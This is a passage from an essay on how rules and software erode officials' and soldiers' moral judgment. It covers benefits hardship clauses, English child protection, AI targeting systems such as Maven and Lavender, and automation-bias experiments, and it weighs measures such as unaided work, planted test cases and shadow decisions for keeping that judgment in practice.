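A hardship clause lets an official depart from a rule when applying it strictly would be seriously unfair in a particular case. The "good cause" provision in the benefits officer's regulations is a modest example. Bovens and Zouridis recommended such clauses in 2002 as a remedy for what they called digital rigidity. They thought citizens should be able to point out circumstances that didn't fit the algorithm, and suggested guaranteeing that a member of staff would look at their situation on request. They also proposed panels of citizens to review how the system was working, so that an agency could change a bad rule instead of repeatedly making the same exception to it.

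A parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal concluded in December 2020 that the childcare legislation had given officials too little room to do justice to individual cases. By then Parliament had amended the law on income-related benefits, adding a hardship clause and allowing the authority to demand a proportionate repayment. In February 2022 the Council of State announced that it would examine more closely whether the harm an official decision does to someone is out of proportion to the decision's purpose. Two years later the government consulted the public on changing general administrative law to give officials in other agencies more room to depart from strict rules.

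These reforms give officials the authority that Palmen lacked, but not the ability to recognise hardship or the time to look for it. If an office has refused exceptions for fifteen years, its staff may have no experience of granting them, and a cautious official will want to know how bad a case has to be to justify one. Without examples to follow, she might grant almost no exceptions, or grant whatever her most sympathetic colleague does.

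A clause that citizens must invoke will also give more exceptions to people who are articulate, or who have a relative who is a lawyer, than to people who are too ill to write a letter. And because every case arrives with a claim of hardship attached, officials get little practice in noticing exceptions that nobody has pointed out. The trainee who sees only the files a system refers to her has the same problem.

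There is also a good argument against relying too much on hardship clauses. If a rule is unfair to one claimant in five, the agency ought to change the rule. A generous clause may let politicians keep a harsh law that sounds tough while officials quietly soften it for those who ask.

### Child protection in England

English child protection shows how an institution can crowd out judgment without forbidding it. After a series of children's deaths, governments kept adding procedures. Social workers had to complete an initial assessment of a child within days and a fuller one within 35 working days, and record both in case-management software built around standard forms. Each requirement had a reason, usually a tragedy in which somebody had failed to do what was now required.

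In 2010 the government asked Eileen Munro, a professor of social policy at the London School of Economics and a former social worker, to review the child protection system. Her final report, *A Child-Centred System* (2011), found that the service had become too focused on following procedure. Staff could meet every deadline and fill in every box without working out whether a child was safe. The recording software made this worse. It took up time that social workers could have spent with families, and it split a child's story into separate fields that were hard to piece back together.

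Targets tracked whether social workers completed forms on time but not how long they spent talking to a frightened child, although no rule stopped them from thinking carefully about each case. Munro also argued that prescribing so much of the work made social workers feel less responsible for their decisions and less satisfied with the job, so more of them left. The remaining staff had heavier caseloads and less experience, which gave managers another reason to rely on procedures.

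Munro recommended cutting the statutory guidance, abolishing the fixed deadlines for assessments and giving each local authority a senior social worker who still handled cases. The government accepted most of this in principle. In 2013 it published much shorter guidance and merged the two assessments into one, but it kept a limit of 45 working days. Keeping a limit wasn't necessarily a mistake, because a deadline protects children whom an overworked team might otherwise forget.

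Social workers regained formal discretion more easily than time with families. A decade later, Josh MacAlister led another review of children's social care and found that social workers still spent less than a third of their working time with families. Removing some forms didn't reduce caseloads or bring back the people who had left. There is also no good measure of whether social workers' judgment improved after 2013. The number of children in care rose over the following years, but that could reflect better recognition of danger, greater caution or more poverty.

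### Which kind of loss

American judges' main problem was that they weren't permitted to use their judgment. Some kept using it and hid this in plea bargains, and most welcomed the return of their discretion. The older judges' lower rate of exceptions looks like a habit left over from the mandatory years. While it lasts, a habit can do nearly as much harm as lost skill, since the defendant gets the same sentence either way. But an institution can hope to change a habit with better examples and a different idea of good work.

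Palmen's memo is also a clear example of someone having judgment but not being allowed to act on it. The Dutch student grants office is the most likely example of people never acquiring the skill, because form processors had no chance to assess a student. In English child protection, experienced staff had too little time to use their judgment, and newcomers probably had too little time to develop it. With the high turnover that Munro described, people who learned the forms would have replaced those who knew how to do the work.

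None of these cases shows that individual officials lost a moral skill they once had, but such a loss would be hard to detect from this evidence. Officials who lack the authority to make an exception can say so, and a reformer or a parliamentary committee will eventually quote them. If their skill has faded, they don't know which cases they are missing, so they have nothing to complain about. Investigations that rely on testimony will therefore find more officials who were prevented from using their judgment than officials who lost it, even if the second group is larger.

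An agency that restores discretion could test at the same time whether its staff can still recognise exceptional cases. It might give them old files containing known injustices, some from before the restrictions and some from during them, and ask which decisions they would change. If they picked out the unjust decisions on the first day, they had lacked only permission. If they improved over the next year with help from experienced colleagues, permission alone wouldn't have been enough.

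## Soldiers and automated targeting advice

Paul Scharre's sniper team could lawfully have shot the young girl who was scouting for the Taliban. Shooting her would also have served the purpose of the rule that permitted it, because a spotter who reports a position can get everyone there killed. In a passage that Hovd quotes, Scharre wrote that soldiers face awful choices in war, "but this wasn't one of them". Her case was exceptional because shooting her would have been unfair even though the rule permitted it.

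Software that marked the girl as a Taliban spotter would have been right. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* argues that a targeting system can correctly identify a legitimate target and still miss the reasons for not attacking. One example is the "naked soldier", an enemy who is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. Philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong to shoot him, but nobody can train a system on every detail that might matter, so a person has to notice such details. Scharre's team watched the girl coming up the trail with her goats, whereas a soldier working from a screen may see only a moving figure with a box around it.

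### What targeting software recommends

Militaries call programs that propose targets "decision-support systems" because a person can accept or reject the proposals. The US military's main one is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir supplies. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage, as Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) explains. The system now receives more than 179 streams of data, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted communications, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), which features the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson.

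An article reposted on SoylentNews describes Palantir's public demonstrations. Yellow outlines mark possible targets, and blue ones mark friendly forces and no-strike areas. The software then recommends a weapon for each target. People still have to check that the software has labelled the object correctly, that the law allows an attack, and that the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive. A commander then approves or refuses the strike.

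This used to take hours or days, partly because planners printed documents and waited for senior officers to review them. Singh's *How AI is reshaping modern warfare* relays a Financial Times report that AI could cut the time to minutes or even seconds. The work also takes fewer people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an American corps that used Maven with only twenty people and performed about as well as a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If both handled the same number of targets, staff time per target fell by 99 per cent. But much of the old time must have gone into finding images and passing messages, so the time for judgment may have fallen by much less.

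Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had picked them. The military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. Both accounts can be true, because a commander may reasonably assume that a target accepted by a specialist has been checked, and so base the final decision on the specialist's click. But the clicks alone don't show whether the targeter had stopped judging the recommendations or agreed with them, and the same is true of the Spanish police who accepted VioGén's scores.

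### Iran, Gaza and Somalia

During the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 2,000 targets in four days, according to Pentagon figures that Singh cites. Newsmax cites an estimate that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Manson reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. The article on SoylentNews quotes a much higher figure, 1,000 recommendations an hour, from the head of the agency then overseeing Maven. These figures count different things, and none measures how long a person looked at each target. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war.

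A strike hit a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. It remains unclear whether AI played any part. A former senior US defence official said that the school may have been on target lists for years and that somebody should have flagged it before the strike. If so, an analyst would have needed to look beyond the entry on the list, as the benefits officer needed to look beyond the missed deadline. Faster software leaves less time for that, although it could also help by comparing old entries with new satellite images. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a hearing in Washington that September where critics gave this warning.

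In Gaza, the Israeli military has used systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, reported that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was a man. The military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described its systems as tools for analysts and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They interpret the use of Lavender as a reflection of how much confidence Israeli commanders required before accepting a target.

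That would make the commanders responsible for the criterion, in the sense of signal detection theory. If they lower it, analysts will approve weaker cases even when they can judge each case as well as before. More training for the analysts wouldn't help much, because the problem would be the policy.

An army might accept some loss of skill if the software spared civilians. But Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Project Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. According to *Maven's dawn* (2026), a version for the monitoring group Airwars, the analysis covers the military's early experiments with AI in Somalia. Civilian deaths rose, but this doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because in 2017, when the project began, the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia, and strikes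 became more frequent.

### Trusting the software too much or too little

Soldiers have made fatal mistakes both by following automated systems and by ignoring them. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Teaching soldiers simply to distrust software would risk more mistakes like the Vincennes crew's.

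To find out who trusts such advice too much, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft. They then gave participants advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly too reluctant to follow the algorithm, while those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much. This automation bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

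The participants were members of the public, not serving soldiers. Horowitz and Kahn thought this made little difference, because relatively junior personnel would do the task in a real military and there was no reason to expect them to do it differently. The later experiment by Kahn and colleagues casts doubt on that. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets showed less automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm better matched its reliability.

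Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in warfighting and AI may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The cadets came from one country and a selective academy, and fewer than half of the 529 invited took part. The survey of the public ended by June 2023, so the cadets had about two more years to get used to chatbots. Horowitz himself told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

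Identifying an aircraft isn't a moral judgment either, so a cadet who is good at it might still fail to notice a reason to hold fire. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the whole survey, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Both experiments tested people only once, so they can't show whether years of working with targeting software change a soldier's judgment. Kahn and colleagues describe the behavioural research on automation bias in militaries as limited.

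### What the institution can do

Hovd argues that soldiers' judgment depends partly on the roles, rules and equipment of the institution they serve, so new technology can make them worse at judging without changing anything about them as people. He thinks individual soldiers' skills are not the main problem, and he rejects Vallor's claim that soldiers can acquire military virtue only in war.

He compares this to basketball. The NBA widened the lane in front of the basket from 6 feet to 12 in 1951, and to 16 in 1964. This reduced the advantage of very tall players such as George Mikan and Wilt Chamberlain. A tall player had the same body and moves the day after the change, but was worse at basketball.

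Hovd also draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a notebook can be part of a person's memory. He thinks a soldier's practical wisdom similarly extends into the military, because no one can defend a country alone. He isn't very worried about knowledge moving from professionals' heads into equipment and procedures, but he does worry about the institution as a whole losing it. On this view, an army could safely replace an officer's memory of where the schools are with a list of places not to bomb, provided somebody kept the list up to date.

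Hovd's main example is autonomous weapons. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that a military can do a million times more killing by buying a million times more of these weapons, because they don't need individual human supervisors. Rifles and remotely piloted drones each need a person to operate them. Hovd thinks people in the military may lack the concepts to understand how such an increase in scale affects the morality of their actions.

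Hovd sees an early case of deskilling in American drone strikes. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, argued that drones did not in themselves violate the laws of war, and that targeted strikes kept the war limited and proportionate. Hovd objects that this ignores what it is like for civilians to live constantly under armed drones. Each of 400 strikes might be proportionate while the campaign as a whole terrorises a region. A drone operator may never see the whole campaign, so Hovd expects deskilling mainly among the military leaders responsible for the campaign.

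This is a plausible account of how good people could run a bad campaign, but the leaders may have always lacked the skill to judge a campaign on that scale, rather than lost it. The commanders who bombed cities in the Second World War also killed huge numbers of people, even though every aircraft had a human crew. Hovd's version is harder to test than a claim about individual officers, because an experimenter can't give a whole army a set of old files and count its mistakes.

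Some historical evidence suggests that an institution can stop using what its members know. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States and its allies sent Human Terrain Teams to study local culture. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, write that commanders arguably set this work aside as the wars came to rely on remote surveillance and targeting. An analyst might have understood why a village had turned against the Americans, but that knowledge was hard to fit into a process that ran on measurable data. The military preferred measurable data long before it had language models, so AI didn't create the problem, though it could make it worse.

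Institutions can also lose moral knowledge through closures and staff cuts, without any software being involved. According to a Brennan Center for Justice report cited in the SoylentNews article, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth closed the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and halved the staff of the office that oversees weapons testing.

### Fewer people who might refuse

Weapons that need fewer operators reduce the number of people who might refuse to use them. This matters on Hovd's account, which draws on Thomas Aquinas. Aquinas held that obedience is never blind and that a soldier must consider whether an order serves the common good. If so, soldiers' deliberation is part of how an army decides, and the army loses it when the soldiers are removed.

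If an unlawful operation needs 100 soldiers, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of refusing and raising the alarm, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If two operators, each just as likely to refuse, can carry out the same operation with autonomous weapons, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98², or about 4 per cent. The first figure may be much too high, because real soldiers watch what their comrades do and don't decide independently. At My Lai, many soldiers joined in the killing, and Hugh Thompson, who intervened, came from a different unit.

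The army has lost a safeguard here, which isn't moral deskilling as such. The 98 soldiers it no longer needs keep their moral skill, and the two operators may have lost none of theirs. Deskilling could follow, though, if commanders learn partly from subordinates who object to an order and explain why. Removing soldiers can also prevent crimes. If there had been no troops in My Lai, none could have lost control there.

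Engineers may take over some of the refusing from soldiers. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter protesting against the company's work on Maven, several engineers resigned, and Google didn't renew the contract. Palantir later took Google's place. Newsmax reports that by April 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to replace Claude in Maven, after Anthropic demanded that the military not use the model for fully automated strikes or for tracking US citizens. In both cases the Pentagon could turn to other companies. Engineers also have to refuse a whole programme or type of use in advance, so they can't object to a particular shooting, such as that of a girl with goats.

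### Learning from past wars

States sometimes examine their own decisions to go to war. In 2009 the British government announced an inquiry into the invasion of Iraq. The inquiry could question ministers and officials about how they had reached their decision, and in 2016 it concluded that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful alternatives.

Some scholars of international politics worry that AI will make this kind of learning harder. If software had forecast the threat from Iraq, an inquiry might have found out what the forecast was but not what produced it. As people came to trust such forecasts, governments might also allow less and less time to check them, and eventually stop. Because a model learns from past conflicts, its advice may favour what states have done before. A government could then become worse at learning from its mistakes even if its officials were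 as capable as ever.

This is still a prediction about how governments will use AI, and in some respects the opposite could happen. For example, a complete record of every forecast might help an inquiry more than the memories of ministers who have reputations to protect. The analysts who wrongly believed in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction made that mistake without AI, and other people still struggled to understand how they had made it.

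### More time to judge

Technology could also improve soldiers' moral judgment by taking them out of danger. Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, argue that soldiers who fight remotely are better able to deliberate than soldiers on a battlefield because they have more time, less stress and little or no fear for their own lives. Armies can therefore reasonably expect more of remote soldiers.

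The philosopher Robert Sparrow doubts that a screen can convey enough of a person's humanity for a drone pilot to feel compassion. Rebera and Wood reply with the case of Ruslan Anitin, a Russian draftee whom Ukrainian drone pilots pursued through his trenches in 2023. He came out, raised his hands and pleaded for his life. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated to strike. Officers of their brigade conferred briefly, and the Ukrainians then guided him to their lines and took him prisoner. One pilot said that although Anitin was an enemy, "I still felt sorry for him".

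The case shows that a pilot can feel compassion for someone he sees only through a camera. But it is a single case, and people may have heard about it because it was unusual. Anitin was trying to surrender, and the law forbids attacking someone who has clearly surrendered, so the Ukrainians mainly had to judge whether he meant it. Scharre's team had no such rule to protect the girl. Above all, Anitin's pleading caught the pilots' attention, and they had time to ask their officers what to do. His case is therefore weak evidence about soldiers who approve hundreds of targets picked out by software.

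Marcus Schulzke, another philosopher, thinks remote pilots should follow stricter rules instead of relying on virtue, partly because superiors can more easily tell whether someone has obeyed a rule. Rebera and Wood answer that rules are less clear in hard cases, where somebody has to interpret them and recognise when an exception applies, so strict rules wouldn't remove the need for moral skill. They also think remote soldiers may trust their software too much and need to stay alert to its limits.

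In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, the same two philosophers describe judgment as a resource that runs out. They imagine a commander whose enemy is massing forces but hasn't attacked. She can manage for now, but if the enemy opens a second front, she will face more decisions than she can make well. She could let an automated system shoot down incoming missiles and save her judgment for decisions that need it more. They would allow this only if she understands the system well enough to set sensible limits on its use. A commander who can't assess her own abilities honestly may have to leave such decisions to someone else.

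Their argument is persuasive for air defence, where missiles may arrive too fast for anyone to think about them and few raise the kind of question the girl did. But it depends on commanders knowing when their judgment is failing, which exhausted people are often bad at noticing. It also depends on the army spending the time it saves on harder decisions. In air defence the enemy decides how many missiles the commander has to stop, but an army choosing its own targets can always choose more. If software cuts the work on each target by 90% and the army then strikes ten times as many, its officers have no more time to think.

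## How institutions can keep the skill in practice

An agency that saves time with software can use some of it to keep its staff's judgment in practice. The officer with the hospital letter has to notice that the file is unusual, weigh the excuse and act on her conclusion. Most measures that regulators and researchers propose exercise only one or two of these abilities, and nobody has yet shown that any of them preserves moral skill over several years.

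### Unaided work

The most direct measure is to have people do some of the work without the machine. Aviation regulators have recommended this since at least January 2013, when the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert after flight data showed pilots making more errors when flying manually. The agency warned that continuous use of automatic systems doesn't reinforce manual skills, and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable.

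There is little evidence that airlines took the advice. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA was poorly equipped to find out how often airline pilots flew manually. An airline's policy can also discourage practice. In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines jet hit a seawall while landing in San Francisco, and three passengers died. American investigators found that the airline had emphasised full use of automation and hadn't encouraged pilots to fly manually on ordinary flights. US airlines must now include some manual flying in simulator training, a rule that is easier to enforce than advice about what pilots do in the air.

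A benefits officer could exercise all three abilities by deciding cases unaided, provided that she gets whole files and her decisions count. But a manager who worries about mistakes will be tempted to give her the easy files, much as a captain will prefer to hand-fly on a clear day. Staff can also practise the wrong part of the job. The pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested could still handle the aircraft but had trouble keeping track of where they were, so an hour of hand-flying might not have helped them much.

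Medical writers make similar recommendations, also before there is evidence to support them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, supports training that preserves their ability to scan and interpret images without AI, but acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in their profession. *Deskilling dilemma* (2026), a medical commentary, raises the concern that clinicians who rely on AI may become less prepared to recognise when its advice conflicts with a patient's interests or values. Practising scans without AI would do little to prevent this unless trainees also talked to patients and helped to decide what to do.

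### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A less demanding measure is to make people record their own answer before they use the machine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to choose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, 75 per cent of which were correct. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw it only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

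When the AI was wrong, people working without it identified the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time. The figure was 8 per cent for those who saw its suggestion immediately, and 27 per cent for those who had to decide before seeing it, wait for it or click to see it. These measures therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. They made no difference to accuracy across all the questions, and deciding first worked no better than the other two. The benefits were also more consistent among people who enjoy demanding mental work, so the officers who most need such measures might gain least from them.

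Ujué Agudo told The New York Times that people should decide before they see an AI's assessment, and she has tested this advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge the guilt of defendants in three invented criminal cases. An AI assessed each case, and its assessment of the last one contradicted the witnesses. Of the 74 people who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 49 (66 per cent) got it right, compared with 28 of the 76 (37 per cent) who judged it afterwards.

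But most of the advantage disappeared once the first group saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers. Only 32 of the 74 (43 per cent) were still right, not significantly better than the 34 per cent of the other group who were right when they responded to the AI. Ten of the 74 adopted the AI's view outright, and the remaining 32 chose "medium probability of guilt", a compromise between the witnesses and the AI. It is hard to say what a benefits officer would do, because she has to either stop a payment or continue it and can't compromise. Still, the experiment suggests that judging first does more to exercise people's noticing and weighing than to help them stand by their answer.

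Experts may be more stubborn. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis first seldom changed it when the AI disagreed. They were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to want a colleague's second opinion when they disagreed with it. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so ignoring it was sometimes a mistake. Recording a diagnosis first took no extra time, though, which would make the practice easier to introduce in a busy office.

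The effect of judging first on accuracy seems to depend on the task and on how good the machine is. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known brain-teasers. People who could try them before getting help from ChatGPT averaged 67 per cent and asked it about twice as many questions as those who had its help from the start, who averaged 49 per cent. But ChatGPT's answers were always right, so the experiment can't show whether people would have caught its mistakes. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 randomised trial, clinicians who consulted the AI first scored 85 per cent on diagnostic cases and those who judged first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be chance. However, those who consulted the AI first did better on final diagnoses and next steps, by about 9 percentage points.

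An agency might accept slightly worse decisions today if judging cases before consulting the machine kept its officers skilled. There is some indirect evidence that it would. In the logic-puzzle experiment from *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people's later skill was more closely associated with how much independent reasoning they kept doing than with how often they asked the AI for help. But nobody has followed officers who judge first for long enough to see whether they stay better at judging cases.

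The measure could also become a formality. If 98 of every 100 stoppages are correct, an officer in a hurry can enter "stop" as her first answer every time and nearly always be right. The agency would then record each entry as an independent judgment, even though she had not assessed the case.

### Planted test cases

Airport security uses a technique called threat image projection, which can catch screeners who miss threats. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, a message tells her that it was a test; otherwise, a message tells her that she missed it.

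A benefits agency could plant invented files among real claims in the same way. One might contain a letter from the fire service and a proposal to stop the payment. If the officer confirmed the proposal, the system would show her what she had overlooked and cancel the decision, so no claimant would suffer. This would mostly give her practice in noticing exceptional cases. She would also learn promptly when she missed one, which seldom happens in the job. Planted files would also make exceptional cases less rare, since an officer who normally meets 20 in 1,000 files would meet twice as many if the agency added another 20.

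An agency could learn a good deal about the whole office from the results, but not much about one officer. If an officer in a benefits office catches 12 of 20 planted cases, her true rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. If fifty officers catch 600 of 1,000, the office's rate is probably within 3 percentage points of 60 per cent. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommended combining data to get a large enough sample, and using a large and representative library of threats.

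Planted cases stop working if people can recognise them. An invented claimant may have no payment history, or a reference number that doesn't fit the usual pattern. An officer who learned to spot these signs would score well while missing real exceptions. Too little variety is also a problem, because if every planted file contained a hospital letter, officers would learn to look for hospital letters.

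The agency also has to know the right answer to each planted case. This is easy when the case is a picture of a gun, and fairly easy when it is a claimant who was in hospital on the day of the deadline. If the claimant has a mediocre excuse, the planted answer would just be the test writer's opinion, and the feedback would train officers to agree with it.

### Moral exercises

Officers could practise weighing reasons together on questions without an agreed answer. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) tested a method for doing this, inspired by how early monastic communities made decisions. The participants were 13 employees of an Italian technology company, 20 people at a workshop on AI ethics and 15 students.

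The employees considered a virtual assistant that their company was developing. Each wrote down a risk they thought important and a recommendation for addressing it. They then sat in a circle and read these aloud without comment, while the others took notes. Each person then chose the recommendation by someone else that they found most relevant. Finally, small groups drew up shortlists, which they combined into a ranking. The full exercise took four hours. The other two groups did a 90-minute version without the shortlists and ranking.

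On a scale of 1 to 5, the employees rated it 4.8 on average for usefulness and 4.2 for how far it had stimulated ethical reflection. The company used a report of the results in developing the assistant. But Crafa and Scantamburlo didn't test the employees' judgment before or after, so the ratings don't show whether it improved. They accept that the effect on people is hard to measure.

The workshop participants, many of whom knew the subject well, tended to use stock phrases from AI ethics such as "human in the loop". Crafa and Scantamburlo suspect that the participants found the invented university in the scenario remote. Benefits officers would probably get more from discussing a claim one of them had decided the week before. They would also need to feel safe disagreeing with their manager. Some of the company's employees thought that reading aloud put everyone on an equal footing, but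 others worried about the hierarchy in the room.

These exercises train people to think about what a system might do wrong, which is different from finding the letter in a particular file. So they might suit the people who design and configure the system at least as well as the officers who use it. Vallor considered whether armies could make up for soldiers' lost skill by cultivating it in software engineers, but asked what the engineers would practise on. Moral exercises are one possible answer, though she doubted that study or simulation alone would be enough.

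### Letting the system assign the practice

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests that software that divides work between people and machines should occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise have given to a machine, purely to maintain their skills. People would explain their judgments in detail, or describe in advance how a decision might go wrong. For junior staff, the system would track each person's progress, choose tasks at the edge of their ability, and gradually withdraw AI help as they improved. The paper doesn't test these proposals.

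Studies of learner drivers give some reason to think that carefully chosen help can improve people's unaided skill. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) describes an assistant that takes account of how its help affects a learner's development. On a racetrack, for example, a student may take a bend well from the ideal line but struggle after drifting wide, so she learns most from practising the recovery. In two studies with 60 learners in a driving simulator, people who used the assistant had half as many collisions as people who practised alone. Their unaided driving also improved up to seven times as much as with ordinary shared control.

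Choosing useful practice cases is harder in a benefits office than in a driving simulator. A simulator can detect that a car has drifted wide, but a claims system can pick out only the kinds of exception it already recognises. A random sample of claims would teach less efficiently, but it would include some of the cases the system gets wrong and does not flag.

Software can also show people how they are using it. In the experiment reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback connecting participants' recent use of an AI assistant with what it meant for their own practice led them to hand over less of their thinking. Similar feedback could show an officer that she had confirmed her last sixty proposals without opening the correspondence. She would then have an accurate picture of her habits, but no more time to change them.

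### The price of practice

Unaided work leads to more errors if the machine is more accurate than the people. Suppose that people err in 8 per cent of cases and the machine errs in 5 per cent. If an agency has its officers decide 1,000 of its 10,000 cases a year unaided to keep in practice, it should expect 80 errors in those cases instead of 50, or about 30 more a year.

The claimants whose files the officers practise on bear the risk of mistakes, while much of the benefit goes to people who claim later. Patients take a similar risk when a trainee doctor treats them, but they can often ask for someone else, whereas a claimant probably won't know that her file was used for practice. Choosing files at random would at least spread the risk fairly, and the agency could have a colleague check any unaided decision to stop a payment before it takes effect. Practising on decisions that nobody can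 reverse, such as whether to fire on a suspected enemy, would be harder to justify.

Practice might be justified if it helps officers catch more of the machine's mistakes in the other 9,000 cases. At a 5 per cent error rate, the machine makes 450 mistakes there. Officers would make up for the 30 extra errors if practice raised the share of those mistakes they catch by 7 percentage points, for example from 40 to 47 per cent, without leading them to overturn more of the machine's correct decisions. If the machine's error rate fell to 2 per cent, practice would cause twice as many extra errors, and there would be fewer machine mistakes to catch.

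| | Machine errs in 5% of cases | Machine errs in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Extra errors from deciding 1,000 cases unaided | 30 | 60 |
| Machine's errors in the other 9,000 cases | 450 | 180 |
| Additional share of those errors that officers must catch to break even | 7% | 33% |

An improvement of 7 percentage points seems possible, but one of 33 points would be remarkable. If the machine were very good, the agency would have to justify practice mainly as insurance. For example, if the regulations changed and the system's error rate rose from 5 to 20 per cent, it would make about 125 more errors a month until somebody noticed. If practised officers noticed two months sooner than unpractised ones, they would prevent about 250 errors, as many as unaided work adds in eight years. However, nobody knows how often this would happen, and a small team of auditors might notice just as quickly.

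The agency can avoid most of the harm by using shadow decisions, in which an officer decides a real case without seeing the machine's answer. If her decision matches the machine's, it takes effect. Otherwise, a senior colleague looks at the file.

This could even reduce errors. Suppose that every decision is simply to stop or continue a payment, and that the officer's mistakes have nothing to do with the machine's. In 1,000 cases, only the officer will be wrong in 76, only the machine in 46, and both in 4. The senior colleague therefore has 122 disagreements to settle. If she gets four in five of them right, about 24 errors remain. Adding the four cases where both were wrong makes 28 errors, compared with 50 if the agency had just followed the machine. She would have to settle at least 62 per cent of the disagreements correctly for the arrangement to do better than the machine alone. (In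 practice the two would often find the same files difficult. There would then be more shared mistakes, and the gain would be smaller.)

Shadow decisions mainly take staff time. At 20 minutes a file, 1,000 files take 333 hours, or about a fifth of one officer's working year, plus the senior colleague's time. Vallor's doubts about simulation apply less here than to a war game, because the officer's answer can change what happens to a real claimant. The officer also practises defending an unpopular conclusion, since every disagreement goes to somebody more senior. Shadow decisions therefore seem more worthwhile than unaided ones for decisions that people can make at a desk and check before they take effect.

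### Time, authority and protection

Training can't help an officer who has no time to open the file. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathology experts made estimates from tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Without time pressure, the experts gave a weight of 0.57 to their own first estimate and 0.41 to the AI's when making their final estimate. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. The change is modest, but the AI's advice influenced the experts whether it would improve their answer or make it worse.

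Agencies sometimes try to slow people down with warnings or boxes to tick. *Intelligent AI Delegation* favours some friction, but warns that people who are asked for confirmation too often get used to it and approve everything. It proposes letting routine decisions through and requiring a justification only when the system is uncertain or the situation is unexpected. That would save officers' attention, but it wouldn't have helped the claimant in hospital, because the system classed the stoppage as routine.

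An officer also needs the authority to override the machine, and enough information to use that authority well. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. A prisoner can be a higher risk than most and still not reoffend, so the other 82 per cent of ratings aren't necessarily mistakes. But the system doesn't display the 18 per cent figure, so the officials using it probably don't know it. An official who assumed that most high-risk prisoners reoffend would have little reason to question the rating.

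Many systems, like the one in the benefits office, make agreement easier than disagreement. An agency could require officers to give a short reason when they confirm a proposal too, at least in a random sample of cases. Officers would still spend longer on exceptional cases, but mostly because those cases need more thought.

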